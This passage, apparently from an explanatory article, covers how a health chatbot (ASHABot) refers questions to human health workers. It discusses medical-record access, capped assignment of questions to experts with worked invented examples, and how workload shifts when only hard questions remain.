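This would help the coordinators most, since they left a quarter of logistical questions unresolved. It would also bring new risks, because the bot would have access to identifiable medical data and the person writing on WhatsApp is often a relative rather than the patient. Sachdeva and colleagues want patients to control what they share and to have another way of getting an answer.

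Access to records could make some mistakes less likely. When one patient wrote only "Reports?", the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test results, which it had no way to check without the records. But if a record were outdated, the bot would give an equally confident wrong answer, and patients might find it more convincing.

A hospital that isn't ready for this could start by automatically messaging patients the day before surgery to tell them when to arrive. This requires a link to the appointment list but no AI, and it would answer the questions that caused the worst surge.

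### Choosing who gets which question

Some questions will still need an expert, and software can share them out under a cap. Let p(i, j) be the estimated probability that expert j answers question i correctly, and let x(i, j) be 1 if she receives it and 0 if not. The software chooses the assignment that maximises

the sum of p(i, j) × x(i, j) over all questions and experts

subject to two constraints. Each question goes to at most one expert, and expert j receives no more than her cap, K(j).

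In this invented example, two experts can take two questions each:

| Question | Expert A is right | Expert B is right | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Vaccination date | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Side effect | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Free treatment | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Expert A is better than B at everything, so without a cap she would get all four questions and answer 3.55 correctly on average. If the software gives her the first two and the rest to B, the average is 3.30. The best assignment under the cap gives A the drug dose and the side effect, where her advantage is largest, for an average of 3.45. That is only 0.10 fewer correct answers than without the cap, and A does half the work.

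The same method can include the AI as an expert with no cap. People then get the questions where they would improve most on the AI's answer, and these may not be the ones where the AI is least confident. The designer can also multiply each probability by the harm a wrong answer would do, so that questions about drug doses take priority over those about visiting hours.

Real assignments are harder because questions arrive one at a time. If A reaches her daily limit by 11 a.m., a dangerous question at noon goes to B, so the software should reserve some of A's capacity for such questions. It also needs good estimates of what each reviewer knows, but ASHABot's ANMs sent far too few answers to show who knows most about vaccines. A short quiz would help, but the ANMs might not welcome it.

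In Meta's experiment with code reviewers, authors passed over colleagues who were free but unsuitable, which suggests that capacity works better as a constraint than as a reason to choose someone. But the experiment only changed a list of suggested reviewers, so it didn't test whether assigning cases under individual caps leads to better answers.

Assigning questions based on past behaviour can also be unfair. If the software considers how likely each expert is to reply, those who ignore questions will receive fewer, and conscientious experts will reach their cap every day. The cap at least limits this imbalance.

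### When only the hard cases remain

All of these methods mainly remove easy questions. In another invented example, a chatbot refers 30 questions a day to experts. Twenty take two minutes each and ten take eight, which adds up to 120 minutes. Better reuse of old answers then removes 15 of the easy ones. Referrals fall by half, but the work falls only to 90 minutes because the average question now takes six minutes instead of four. A cap of five questions now means about 30 minutes of work instead of 20. An organisation that counts questions will think it has halved the burden, so it should set the cap in minutes or use weights, as the cytology laboratories do.

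Hard questions can also be more worrying to answer. An expert who gets only ambiguous symptoms and unusual doses is more likely to be blamed for each reply, and has no quick successes in between. The ANMs found basic questions tiresome, but they could answer them. If every question took as much research as the one about ectopic pregnancy, the ANMs might stop opening questions.

Removing routine AI answers from the queue gives reviewers more reason to stay alert, because errors make up a larger share of the answers that remain. Some of the routine answers will still be wrong, so a small random sample of them should stay in the queue.

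Harder referrals may also need different experts. An ANM with 18 months of training can settle most questions about vaccination dates, but may not be able to settle the questions that are left once the bot answers those itself. Someone would then have to pay for a doctor's time, even though there were fewer referrals.
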